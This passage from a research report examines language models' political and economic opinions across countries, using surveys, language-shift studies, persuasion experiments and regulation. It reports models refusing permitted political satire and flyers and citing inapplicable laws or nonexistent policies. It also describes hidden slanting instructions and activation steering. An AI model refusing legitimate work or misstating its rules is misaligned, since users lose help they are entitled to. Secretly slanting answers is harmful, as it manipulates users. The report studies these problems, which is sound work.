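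A global middle would be steadier, but where it falls depends on how the developer weights people and countries. Counting every person equally gives India and China more than a third of the weight and Norway less than a tenth of one percent, while counting every country equally gives one Norwegian over 200 times the weight of one Indian. Either way, the result combines the views of people who do not make decisions together as one public.

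The remaining option is to stop looking for a middle position. On the jobs question, the model could give each main view equal space in every country and add that about one in nine Americans and half of Hungarians firmly support a guarantee. The survey figures would inform the reader but not affect how much space each view gets. If the model cited the wrong country's public, that sentence would be less relevant, but the balance of the answer would not change.

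This seems the best of the options for questions that depend mainly on values, but it has drawbacks. The developer still needs a rule for which views to include. Admitting any view with substantial support in at least one of several countries would stop a local consensus from hiding foreign alternatives, but it could also put eight views into a 300-word answer. A Norwegian might also see equal space for private health insurance as a slant towards the American right.

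### A study that could settle it

A direct test would show the same answers on the same economic issues to people in several countries. Let $s_{aic}$ be the average slant that people in country $c$ see in answer $a$ on issue $i$, with positive numbers meaning too favourable to government. As a first approximation,

$$s_{aic} = \theta_{ai} - m_{ic}$$

where $\theta_{ai}$ is the answer's position and $m_{ic}$ is the point that people in that country consider neutral. Because $\theta_{ai}$ is the same everywhere, it cancels when researchers compare two countries. Suppose an answer on health care scores 0.6 in the United States and −0.3 in Norway (invented figures). The two neutral points are then 0.9 apart, and no single answer can look neutral to both publics on average. The gap could be close to zero on another issue, such as help for industry.

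A study of whether one answer could serve every country would need representative samples that include the left and the right in each country, and careful checks of the translations. Raters should not know which model wrote an answer. Since "left" means different things in different countries, it would be better to ask raters whether an answer is too favourable to government or to markets than whether it leans left or right. Raters should also say whether it presents their own view fairly, as Stray's measure of equal approval requires. If most people on both sides in every country said it did, one answer could serve them all even if their neutral points differed.

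Such a study would be affordable, since it would need less than a sixth as many ratings as the Stanford study. About 400 ratings of each answer in each country would usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two countries. With six issues, three versions of each answer and four countries, that comes to 28,800 ratings.

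## Whether models can represent a country's views accurately

A model can fit its answers to a country's opinions only if it represents those opinions accurately. Researchers test this by giving models questions from international surveys and comparing their answers with those of the survey respondents. Only a few of the questions are about taxes, welfare or ownership, so a model can score well overall but poorly on economic issues.

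### Scoring closeness to a public

The best-known early method comes from Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions from Pew and the World Values Survey in a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. For each question, they compared the probability that an Anthropic model gave to each answer with the share of people in a country who chose it. If $P$ is the model's distribution over the answers, $Q$ is the country's, and $M$ is the average of the two, then

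$$\text{similarity} = 1-\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M)}, \qquad D(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}$$

The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the Jensen-Shannon distance. With logarithms to base 2, the similarity is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have no answer in common. A country's overall score is its average similarity over all the questions.

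One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41.2 percent of Americans chose it. If the two options are treated as the only answers, $M$ is 21.3 percent for the economy and 78.7 percent for democracy. $D$ is then 0.267 for the model and 0.145 for the Americans. The average of these two values is 0.206, and its square root is 0.454. Subtracting this from 1 gives a similarity of about 0.55. The same calculation gives lower similarities for two other countries.

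| Public | Share choosing "a strong economy" | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.55 |
| Turkey | 48.7% | 0.49 |
| Russia | 83.1% | 0.22 |

The model's answers are closest to the Americans' answers, but not very close, because two in five Americans rejected the answer it almost always gave. A model that always gives the same answer can't closely match a divided public. To match the Turks, it would have to choose each answer about half the time.

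The score also doesn't measure how close two answers are on the scale. If everyone in a country chose "agree", a model that always said "strongly agree" would score no better than one that always said "strongly disagree". Several later studies therefore count how many steps apart the answers are.

### Naming the country or using its language

When the question mentioned no country, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues then asked how someone from a particular country would respond, and the answers became most similar to those of people in that country. Some of the changes were crude, however. About 31 percent of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, but the model gave that answer a probability of 73.9 percent when asked about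 Russia. It gave "morally acceptable", which 42.1 percent of Russians chose, a probability of only 0.5 percent.

Translating the questions did not help the model match national opinion. When the researchers asked in Russian, the model's answers stayed closer to American, Canadian and some European opinion than to Russian opinion. They found no better match when they asked in Chinese or Turkish.

Newer models show some of the same limits. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in seven languages, covering 13 countries. They measured the gap between each model's answer and the country's responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much that gap shrank compared with a plain English question. A negative number in the table means the gap grew.

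| Model | Question in a local language | User says which country they are from | Model told to answer as someone from there | Model asked to predict an answer from there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language moved the models' answers by between 0.11 and 0.14 on average, but mostly not towards the views of people who speak that language. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did equally well when told to answer as a local. But asking for a prediction closed only about a fifth of GPT-5.4's original gap of 0.343.

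Six of the questions form a scale for redistribution and state responsibility. They include the questions on ownership and individual responsibility, on which Americans, Russians and Iraqis differed. When the models were asked for a prediction, GPT-5.4's answers moved 0.165 closer to the public's on this scale, Gemini's 0.067 closer and Qwen's 0.053 closer, while Claude's moved 0.037 further away. One model's success is weak evidence that another could describe a country's economic opinions.

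All four models had more trouble with Britain, Canada and the United States than with countries such as Egypt, India and China. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models can reproduce large, familiar contrasts, such as those between religious and secular countries, more easily than small differences between similar countries. If so, a model could find it hard to distinguish Norwegian from Danish views on private clinics.

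The researchers also tested three models built for particular languages: Jais for Arabic, a small YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. None predicted local opinion as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini. This suggests that building a model locally doesn't guarantee a better match, though these models are fairly small and a large national model might do better.

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) got better results by changing the language of the questions. They asked models to state a percentage for every possible answer, across eight languages and ten countries. Using a country's own language improved the match with that country's views in more than 82 percent of 240 comparisons. The gains were modest. Without any other help, the average score rose from 0.812 to 0.837 for China and from 0.841 to 0.861 for Germany, on a scale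 where 1 is a perfect match.

The two studies may disagree because their tasks differ. Estimating percentages is like forecasting a poll, and a question in German suggests that the poll is of Germans. Wedgwood and colleagues made the models pick one answer, which is closer to taking a position. A model might therefore estimate Germans' views more accurately when asked in German, but still pick an answer that is no more typical of Germans.

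### What changes when only the language changes

Models' answers often change with the language of the question, even when nobody wants them to. In a preliminary draft, *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 World Values Survey questions to four American and Chinese models in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, asking each question 300 times. The answers grouped more by language than by model. The differences between languages were small on most questions but large on some.

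Mainland China uses simplified characters and Taiwan uses traditional ones, and the researchers used the survey wording from each place. The models' answers in the two kinds of Chinese were very similar, and both differed more from the English ones. If the models were reflecting local opinion, their answers in the two scripts should have differed wherever the two publics disagree. When Han and Liu placed models and survey respondents on a common ideological scale, the models' positions also differed from those of the people in each language. The models' answers seem to have depended on the language being Chinese, and little on where the reader might live.

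The direction of a shift can also depend on which country the question is about. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, gave four models 36,000 prompts that combined 60 issues from American and Chinese news with 100 writing tasks, in three framings and in both English and Chinese. The models' answers were generally less neutral and more positive in Chinese than in English, especially about China. On China-related issues, the share of wholly favourable texts rose from 7.0 percent in English to 16.7 percent in Chinese for Meta's Llama 3.3, and from 10.9 to 30.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3. On some disputes between the two countries, such as American policy on Taiwan, models were more critical of the United States in Chinese.

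Across all the issues, language mattered somewhat more than the developer's region. But most of the issues are about diplomacy, security or human rights. A few are partly economic, including China's push for technological self-reliance and American protectionism. Llama's answers on these two were among those that changed most between languages. Both issues involve state intervention, but also rivalry between the two countries. A text in Chinese that praises the self-reliance policy may reflect sympathy for China, and may not indicate how the model would answer a Chinese user's question about pensions.

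Political Compass studies are more directly relevant to taxes and welfare. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) gave the test to seven open models in 14 languages, with 11 paraphrases of every statement. Larger models scored further towards the libertarian left, but their positions varied significantly between languages.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to steer models' political answers. The researchers adjusted some of the models' activations, which are numbers a model computes as it answers, to push the answers towards one side. This moved the models' positions in several languages. The paper's tests included English, French, Romanian, Turkish and Slovenian. A developer with access to a model's activations could therefore give it a different political stance in each language.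 Making the stance match what Romanians or Turks think would be harder, and the researchers did not try it.

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) tested five models in English, Spanish and French and compared every pair on separate economic and social axes. On each axis, four or five of the ten pairs changed order when the language changed from English to Spanish or French. For example, a model to the left of another on economics in English could be to its right in Spanish. Some pairs were almost level in English, so a small shift could reverse them.

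The broad pattern survived when the researchers replaced the official translations with independent ones, so it wasn't just the result of one bad translation. But the size of individual shifts, and sometimes their direction, still depended on the wording. Other studies have found smaller effects. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite work by Weeber and others that used 239 statements from voting quizzes and found very few significant differences between five Western European languages. In *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), the average stance across economic and social statements combined was indistinguishable from neutral in many languages, including German, French and Spanish, but clearly differed from neutral in others, such as Portuguese and Persian.

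Economic questions may be less sensitive to language than some others. In a study of 16 languages by Amayuelas and colleagues, language explained 11.4 percent of the variation on democracy and 11.2 percent on gender, but only 2.8 percent on renewable energy. However, renewable energy is only one policy topic and a poor stand-in for redistribution.

### Dividing a social budget for Spain and Germany

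A budget forces a model to choose between priorities, unlike an agree-or-disagree statement. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, May 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 each divided a national social budget. The prompt described the models as public policy experts. The budget was $390 billion for Spain and $1.2 trillion for Germany, to be divided among 12 areas containing 72 sub-categories.

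The prompt also described each country's problems. Spain's included youth unemployment, a housing crisis, ageing and poorly funded long-term care. Germany's included ageing, the integration of more than 2 million refugees, the energy transition and housing shortages in big cities. The four models each answered six times per country, producing 48 budgets. The table gives the average share for pensions and older people. Grok's figure for Spain is derived from the four-model average.

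| | Spain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.6% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.4% | 13.7% |
| Grok 4 | About 11% | About 15% |
| GPT-4o | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| Actual spending (approximate European range) | 40–45% | 40–45% |

The budgets varied much more by model than by country. Claude gave Spanish pensions a share almost 18 points higher than GPT-4o did, while no model changed its pension share by more than about 6 points between the two countries. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each produced nearly the same budget for both countries.

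Claude's budget changed most between the two countries, with pensions ahead of health in Spain (25.6 against 22.4 percent) and health ahead of pensions in Germany (25.7 against 19.7 percent). Grok raised migration and integration from 3.4 percent in Spain to 4.8 percent in Germany, in line with the prompt's mention of refugees. Both changes could come from the descriptions in the prompt rather than from what the models had learned about Spain or Germany. Claude and DeepSeek, an American and a Chinese model, had the most similar budgets, with a correlation of 0.99 for Spain and 0.97 for Germany.

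All four models allocated far less to pensions than European governments do. They gave housing more than 8 percent on average, compared with an actual share of about 2 percent, and gave employment about twice its actual share. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect what people talk about, such as the housing crisis, more than what governments spend.

The design of the task may explain a good deal of this. The prompt named housing as a problem in both countries. The list also included education, justice and the environment, which make up little or none of the social spending used as the benchmark, so any money given to them left less for the other categories. Pensions had only 5 of the 72 sub-categories, while housing had 7. An even split across the sub-categories would give housing 9.7 percent and pensions 6.9 percent, which is close to GPT-4o's pension share.

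The benchmark also does not measure public opinion. A Spaniard may accept that the government owes pensions to people who have paid contributions for decades and still want it to spend much more on housing. Spain and Germany also divide their social spending in fairly similar ways, so GPT-4o's nearly identical budgets for the two countries are not necessarily a mistake. To find out whether a model represents Spanish priorities, researchers would have to give the same budget task to a representative sample of Spaniards.

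### People a national average leaves out

A model can match a country's average view and still differ from many of its people, since most disagreement about the state and the market is within countries. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. It scored how close each person's answers were to each model's, from 0 to 1.

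On average, the models were closest to Swedes and furthest from Bulgarians, with a gap of 0.09. They were also closer to people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs. The gap between people who were comfortable on their household income and those who found it very difficult to manage was about 0.04. Depending on the model, a person's country explained between 7 and 28 percent of the variation in individual scores, about as much as the 15 other traits combined, which included income, education, occupation and religion. Country and these traits together explained between 28 and 43 percent.

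Wightman and colleagues also adjusted the national samples to have similar mixes of these traits, and the differences between countries hardly changed. Both nationality and class therefore matter, and a model adapted only to a country could still be closer to the views of that country's better-off citizens.

Only one of the study's questions, on whether government should reduce income differences, was directly about redistribution, so the result doesn't show that models share the economic views of the well-off. Others covered trust, climate change, gay rights and personal values, and highly educated Europeans may be closer to the models mainly on those. Richer people tend to want less redistribution, while models usually lean left on economics, so models could even be closer to poorer people on the redistribution question. The study doesn't report results for that question separately.

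Training a model to match countries more closely can create another problem. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) trained six small open models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, then had them answer as people described by country, age, class, education and other traits. It measured alignment (how closely the answers matched those of the real respondents) and diversity (how much the answers differed between people from different countries).

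After training, alignment rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But diversity fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11 for every model, compared with 37.9 among the real respondents. The trained models gave nearly everyone the same answer. When asked about trust in people of another nationality, almost all the models always chose "do not trust very much", although 53.8 percent of the real respondents trusted such people somewhat.

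The way the researchers scored alignment helps to explain how both results can occur together. Suppose 60 percent of Hungarians and 55 percent of Americans favour a policy, and the model can't tell which individuals do (invented figures). If it always says yes, it matches 60 percent of Hungarians and 55 percent of Americans. If it says yes only as often as each public does, it matches

$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$$

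of Hungarians and 50.5 percent of Americans. The model that reproduces both publics faithfully gets the lower score, and the one that erases the minority in each country, along with the difference between the countries, gets the higher one. GlobalOpinionQA's measure would favour the faithful model because it compares whole distributions.

Zhang and colleagues tested only one kind of training, and their models had between 4 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Other methods might preserve more diversity. A government that orders a model adapted to its culture should still ask for measures of both alignment and diversity, because a developer could report a real improvement in alignment for a model that had stopped representing minorities.

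### Which kinds of localisation the evidence supports

None of this counts against answering in the user's language or using the right national laws and facts. The evidence also gives some support for having models describe what people in a country think, since models are better at predicting a public's answers than at adopting them. Where a survey exists, however, the model should look up and cite the figures. A poll of Norwegians on state ownership would be more reliable than GPT-5.4's guess about their views, and the user could check the poll.

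If a developer wants the range of mainstream views to vary by country, it should likewise set that range from surveys, including the views of sizeable minorities. It can't rely on the model to infer the range from the language or the name of the country. The case for letting a model endorse the local view is weaker still. Even if a model ought to side with each country's majority, it would have to identify the majority view on the particular policy correctly, and no study here shows that a model can do that reliably for economic questions.

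When a model's political stance shifts unintentionally with the language of the question, the shift looks mostly like a fault. It could count as local fit if it brought the answer closer to the views of its likely readers on the issue they asked about. Liu and colleagues found some movement of that kind. But Wedgwood and colleagues found that changing the language alone usually brought no improvement, and the two kinds of Chinese produced nearly the same answers for two different societies. Amayuelas and colleagues found no more connection between the shifts and cultural values than chance would produce.

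When a model's answers differ between languages, users can hardly detect the fault. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that people who use a model in one language don't see what it tells people in another, so they can't complain about the difference or switch products because of it. OpenAI's policy that localisation may not change the balance of facts doesn't help much if the balance changes without anyone deciding to localise the model.

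Developers could look for the fault by naming the country in the question and changing only the language. "Should Norway abolish its wealth tax?" calls for the same facts about Norway whether somebody asks it in Norwegian, English or Polish. If the answer in one language gives the case for abolition twice as much space as the answer in another, adapting to the country can't explain the difference, because both answers are about Norway. Developers would have to compare averages over many wordings, since a single pair of answers would prove little.

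## How much influence a default gives, and who controls it

A lean in a model's default answers matters more if it changes what users think. Several experiments show that talking to a model can do that, but the largest ones used models that had been told to persuade. Researchers know less about the everyday case, in which someone asks about rent control and gets an answer that gives one side slightly more space.

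### Models told to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss one of 707 political issues with a model that argued for an assigned side. Before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements on the issue. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

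In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the top two candidates in national elections. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave American partisans a model with a hidden slant and asked them to divide a city budget.

| Experiment | Participants | Immediate effect | Effect after a month or more |
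|---|---|---|---|
| Policy issues, UK | 76,977 | 8.6 to 11.8 points of agreement, for four leading models | 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect |
| Presidential election, US | More than 2,300 | About 2 to 4 points in candidate ratings | About a third |
| National elections, Canada and Poland | Canadian and Polish voters | About 10 points in candidate ratings | About a third |
| City budget, US | 299 | About 3 points of the budget moved to or from welfare | No follow-up |

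The American election effects also differed by party. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris model, while Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump after talking to a pro-Trump one. The larger effects in Canada and Poland suggest that the American figures may not hold in Norway or Hungary. Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may differ outside an experiment.

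In the British experiments, telling a model to supply information raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while giving it details about the person added less than half a point on average. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

A 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 also changed people's opinions without any conversation. Conversations were 41 percent more persuasive than messages with GPT-4o and 52 percent more with GPT-4.5, which implies that the messages moved people by about seven points. Ordinary answers about taxes are often about 200 words long, but few of them argue for one side throughout.

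Training can affect a model's persuasiveness more than size does. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points. They also raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to nine by having a second model choose its most persuasive replies. A political party or a government could do the same without owning a leading model. AI now persuades people better than human experts do in text conversations, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

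### The effect of an ordinary answer

The city budget experiment is closer to everyday use, because people asked a model for help and did not know it might be slanted. Each participant played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They made a first allocation, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and then made a final one. Hidden instructions made the model liberal or conservative for some participants and neutral for the rest.

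Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised welfare's share of the budget by 3.4 percentage points on average, and Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut it by 2.7. The differences from the changes people made after talking to the neutral model fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06 and 0.08), but the effects on education were clearer. Almost half the participants asked the model for its opinion on the budget, so a model's political lean could have more influence on this kind of task than on a factual question.

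In a second task, the same people asked a model about obscure political topics, and most began by asking what the topic was. On topics that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, the neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left, and the liberal model moved them no further. An ordinary answer can therefore change opinions as much as a slanted one when people know little about an issue. Some of that change may be learning. People also probably have firmer views on taxing the rich than on multifamily housing.

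The 2026 experiment with hidden arguments for and against a universal basic income found little effect on political views after eight weeks. This is the most relevant result for an economic default, and it is a good reason not to assume that everyday use produces the ten-point effects found with open persuasion.

Nobody knows what years of mildly slanted answers would do. Suppose one such answer moves a person by $d$ points, a fraction $r$ of the shift survives each month, and the person gets one answer like it every month. The shift would build up to

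$$d + dr + dr^2 + \dots = \frac{d}{1-r}$$

If $d$ were 1 (an invented figure) and $r$ were 0.4, roughly as in the British follow-up, the total would approach 1.7 points. If opinions were spread evenly over the 100-point scale, this would move one or two people in a hundred across the midpoint, which could decide a close referendum if the model leaned the same way with everyone. But the formula holds only if every answer has as much effect as the first and the effect fades at a steady rate. The eight-week result also suggests that $d$ may be close to zero.

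### American rules on neutrality

The company that trains a model has the most direct control over its default, but governments have begun to set limits. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model must be truthful and objective when people ask it for facts or analysis. It must also be nonpartisan, and its developer may not intentionally encode "partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them.

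The order binds federal agencies and, through their contracts, the companies that sell to them. It doesn't regulate what chatbots tell private citizens, though a company that adjusts a model for government buyers may well sell the same model to everyone else.

The order's examples of ideology are about race and gender, but its second principle would also apply to economics. A hidden instruction to favour either lower taxes or a wealth tax would break it. A lean that a model picked up from its training text might not break it, because the principle covers only judgments that a developer encodes on purpose. An openly libertarian chatbot could comply, since sellers can meet the principle by disclosing the system prompt or other documents that reveal the model's slant.

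The director of the White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Sellers must supply basic documents about the model and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests and for any changes the company has made to comply with another government's regulations. A company that altered its model to satisfy a foreign law might therefore have to tell the US government, even if it hadn't told its users. The guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director extends it. In May 2026, the Department of Energy gave its contracting officers instructions on the subject in *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (DOE, 2026).

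Standard contract terms have since become looser. In June 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, proposed requiring contractors to "ensure" their models follow the principles, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version mostly removes explicit references to the principles, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity on factual questions. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. The new terms took effect on 19 October, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

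Who runs those tests matters a lot. Suppose a Treasury official asks how much a wealth tax would raise. If the model adds that the rich ought to pay more, most people would call that unsolicited ideology. Adding that people have a right to keep what they earn is equally unsolicited, but an official who agrees might not notice.

A separate proposal would affect private users too. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a policy statement about AI companies with hidden ideological aims. The FTC argues that a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its model's answers to serve such aims. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version. A company could avoid liability by telling users about its aims, but Arnold & Porter (2026), another law firm, says the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent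 enough to change what users expect, so a sentence deep in the terms of service would probably not be enough.

EFF (2026), a digital rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argues that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC judge which AI answers are accurate enough, and that the vague wording would let officials informally pressure companies. This objection is especially strong on economic questions, because a government usually has its own tax policy to defend. If the FTC punished a company for understating the benefits of a tax cut, it would be hard to tell whether the agency was protecting consumers or acting for political reasons.

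Courts could limit a government's influence over a model's default by blocking such a rule, but they are unlikely to choose the default themselves. The executive order creates no right that the public can enforce, so a user who gets a slanted answer can't sue under it.

### China's core socialist values

China regulates what chatbots may tell the public, not only what the government buys. Its 2023 measures apply to companies that offer generative AI services to people in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, according to ETO's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and, in the law firm Sidley's 2023 translation, forbids inciting people to subvert state power or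 overthrow the socialist system.

China's official list of twelve core values includes prosperity, equality and justice, but does not mention taxes or ownership. A chatbot could follow the rule and still give arguments for and against a property tax or more public health insurance. Privatisation is a harder case, because the Chinese constitution makes public ownership the basis of the socialist economic system. A model could probably discuss selling one loss-making steel company, but an argument for selling most state companies might look like an attack on the system. An AI company that fears a penalty has good reason to make its model avoid that argument.

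This could leave out views that some Chinese people hold. In the World Values Survey, Chinese answers on private and state ownership averaged close to the middle but varied widely. A default that followed those answers would have to give substantial space to the case for more private ownership.

The measures are still in force, and enforcement has become stricter. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that regulators removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content in a national campaign, and that chatbot services including Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao tightened their review of training data and answers. The campaign's stated targets were false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to minors, so the removals are weak evidence of how regulators treat economic opinions. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the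 stricter enforcement mainly to rules on labelling AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors.

### Refusals to criticise restrictive governments

Restrictions on speech in one country can affect users elsewhere. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies. Its researchers sent requests in English from an Australian internet address, asking for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the models refused 14 percent of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK or the US, and 34 percent of those about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey.

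ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, says Claude agreed to write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but not against the Thai king, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the Thai king and cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which doesn't apply to someone in Australia.

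The models were also more likely to advise against joining protests aimed at the restrictive governments. They usually gave safety or legal risk as the reason, rather than approval of the government.

The Board could not determine why the models behaved this way. They might have learned the restrictions from their training data, or their developers might have deliberately made them cautious. Protesting is also more dangerous in Saudi Arabia than in Chile, so some refusals may be meant to protect the people who would carry the flyer. The researchers chose the countries as clear examples of the two kinds of law, so the gap might be smaller among less extreme cases. Calvert, a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, still considers this a real problem and calls the FTC's worry about companies with bad motives speculative (Calvert 2026, in *Chilling Political Dissent*).

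None of the prompts was about economic policy, but that is hard to separate from criticism of the government where the state or the ruler's family owns much of the economy. Someone who writes a flyer against a cut in fuel subsidies, or says the national oil company wastes money, is also criticising the people who run the country. A model that readily compares tax rates in Norway might therefore refuse to help with an economic argument in Saudi Arabia.

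The results also make it harder to base a local default on local sources. A developer would normally learn what people in a country think from its published writing and opinion surveys. But a restrictive government can censor the writing, and people who fear the government may give interviewers safe answers. A model that based its view of mainstream opinion on these sources could repeat the government's views to the people it governs.

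A separate study, published in Nature in May 2026, suggests that something like this already happens by accident. According to the Associated Press, the study found that models can absorb government influence from the non-English text they learn from. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it isn't generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition of democracy. The study found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence the chatbots.

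A company that operates in a restrictive country may have to obey its speech laws. Social media companies sometimes comply by blocking content only in that country. The Oversight Board's test shows that AI models don't reliably limit such restrictions to the country that imposes them. The test also gives a developer reason to keep legal compliance separate from claims about local opinion. If Saudi law forbids a model to criticise a spending decision, the model can disclose that restriction instead of implying that Saudis support the decision.

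### Ways to check whoever sets the default

The simplest remedy is for companies to publish their rules. People could then see whether a company wants its models to balance views on taxes, follow local opinion or give a verdict. The Oversight Board also wants companies to publish how they respond when governments ask them to restrict answers. But models don't always follow published rules, and they can describe a company's rules wrongly. In the Board's test, some models refused to write a flyer criticising a leader, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders. As far as the Board could tell, no such policy existed, and the same models wrote the flyer when it was about Trump or King Charles.

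A notice in the answer itself would tell users about a change when it affects them. OpenAI already promises one when the law makes it omit something. The Oversight Board would also have the notice name the country and the restriction, and would extend it to informal pressure from governments. Such a notice could be as short as "Thai law limits what this answer can say about the monarchy." But a company can disclose only the changes it knows about. If the model learned from censored text to avoid a subject, there was no decision to disclose. Even a notice that users see may not protect them. In the American budget experiment, people who noticed the model's bias were influenced about as much as those who did not, though the researchers did not randomly assign who noticed.

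*Citizen panels* would let members of the public decide how a model should handle questions about the state and the market. A company or a public body would choose the members by lottery and give them time and information. The American experiment with 145 raters chosen by lottery, described earlier, shows that developers can train a model on the judgements of such a group. A panel has a better claim to speak for Norwegians than a company in San Francisco, and its organisers could ask it to choose a procedure, such as equal space for each main view, rather than a verdict on the wealth tax.

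If a panel does choose verdicts, chance can strongly affect them. Suppose 52 percent of a country supports a policy and 48 percent opposes it. A random panel of 145 people would have a majority against the policy almost a third of the time, and the model would repeat that verdict to millions of users. Larger panels would reduce this problem, but they wouldn't give the losing 48 percent a reason to accept the verdict. A more serious objection is that panels work worst where people most need protection from their government. Someone who could go to prison for criticising the king can't deliberate freely about what a model should say about the king's spending.

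Audits by local researchers rely less on what a company says about itself. They know which views a fair answer should include and which translations sound loaded, and they can repeat a test as models change. The Future of Free Speech, a research organisation, assessed the rules and answers of six leading systems in February 2024 and found many undue restrictions. In April 2025 it reported that some models had become more open. Researchers in Norway or Hungary could similarly check how much space models give each side of a tax debate in the local language.

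However, an audit can't determine what a fair answer is. The Swedish study's measure, for example, did not distinguish between a centrist model and one that supported every proposal. Two teams with different standards could give the same model opposite marks, and a company could advertise whichever result it preferred. Local researchers can reduce that risk by publishing their questions and scoring rules before testing. In a country that punishes political criticism, they may also need colleagues abroad to run the tests and publish the results.
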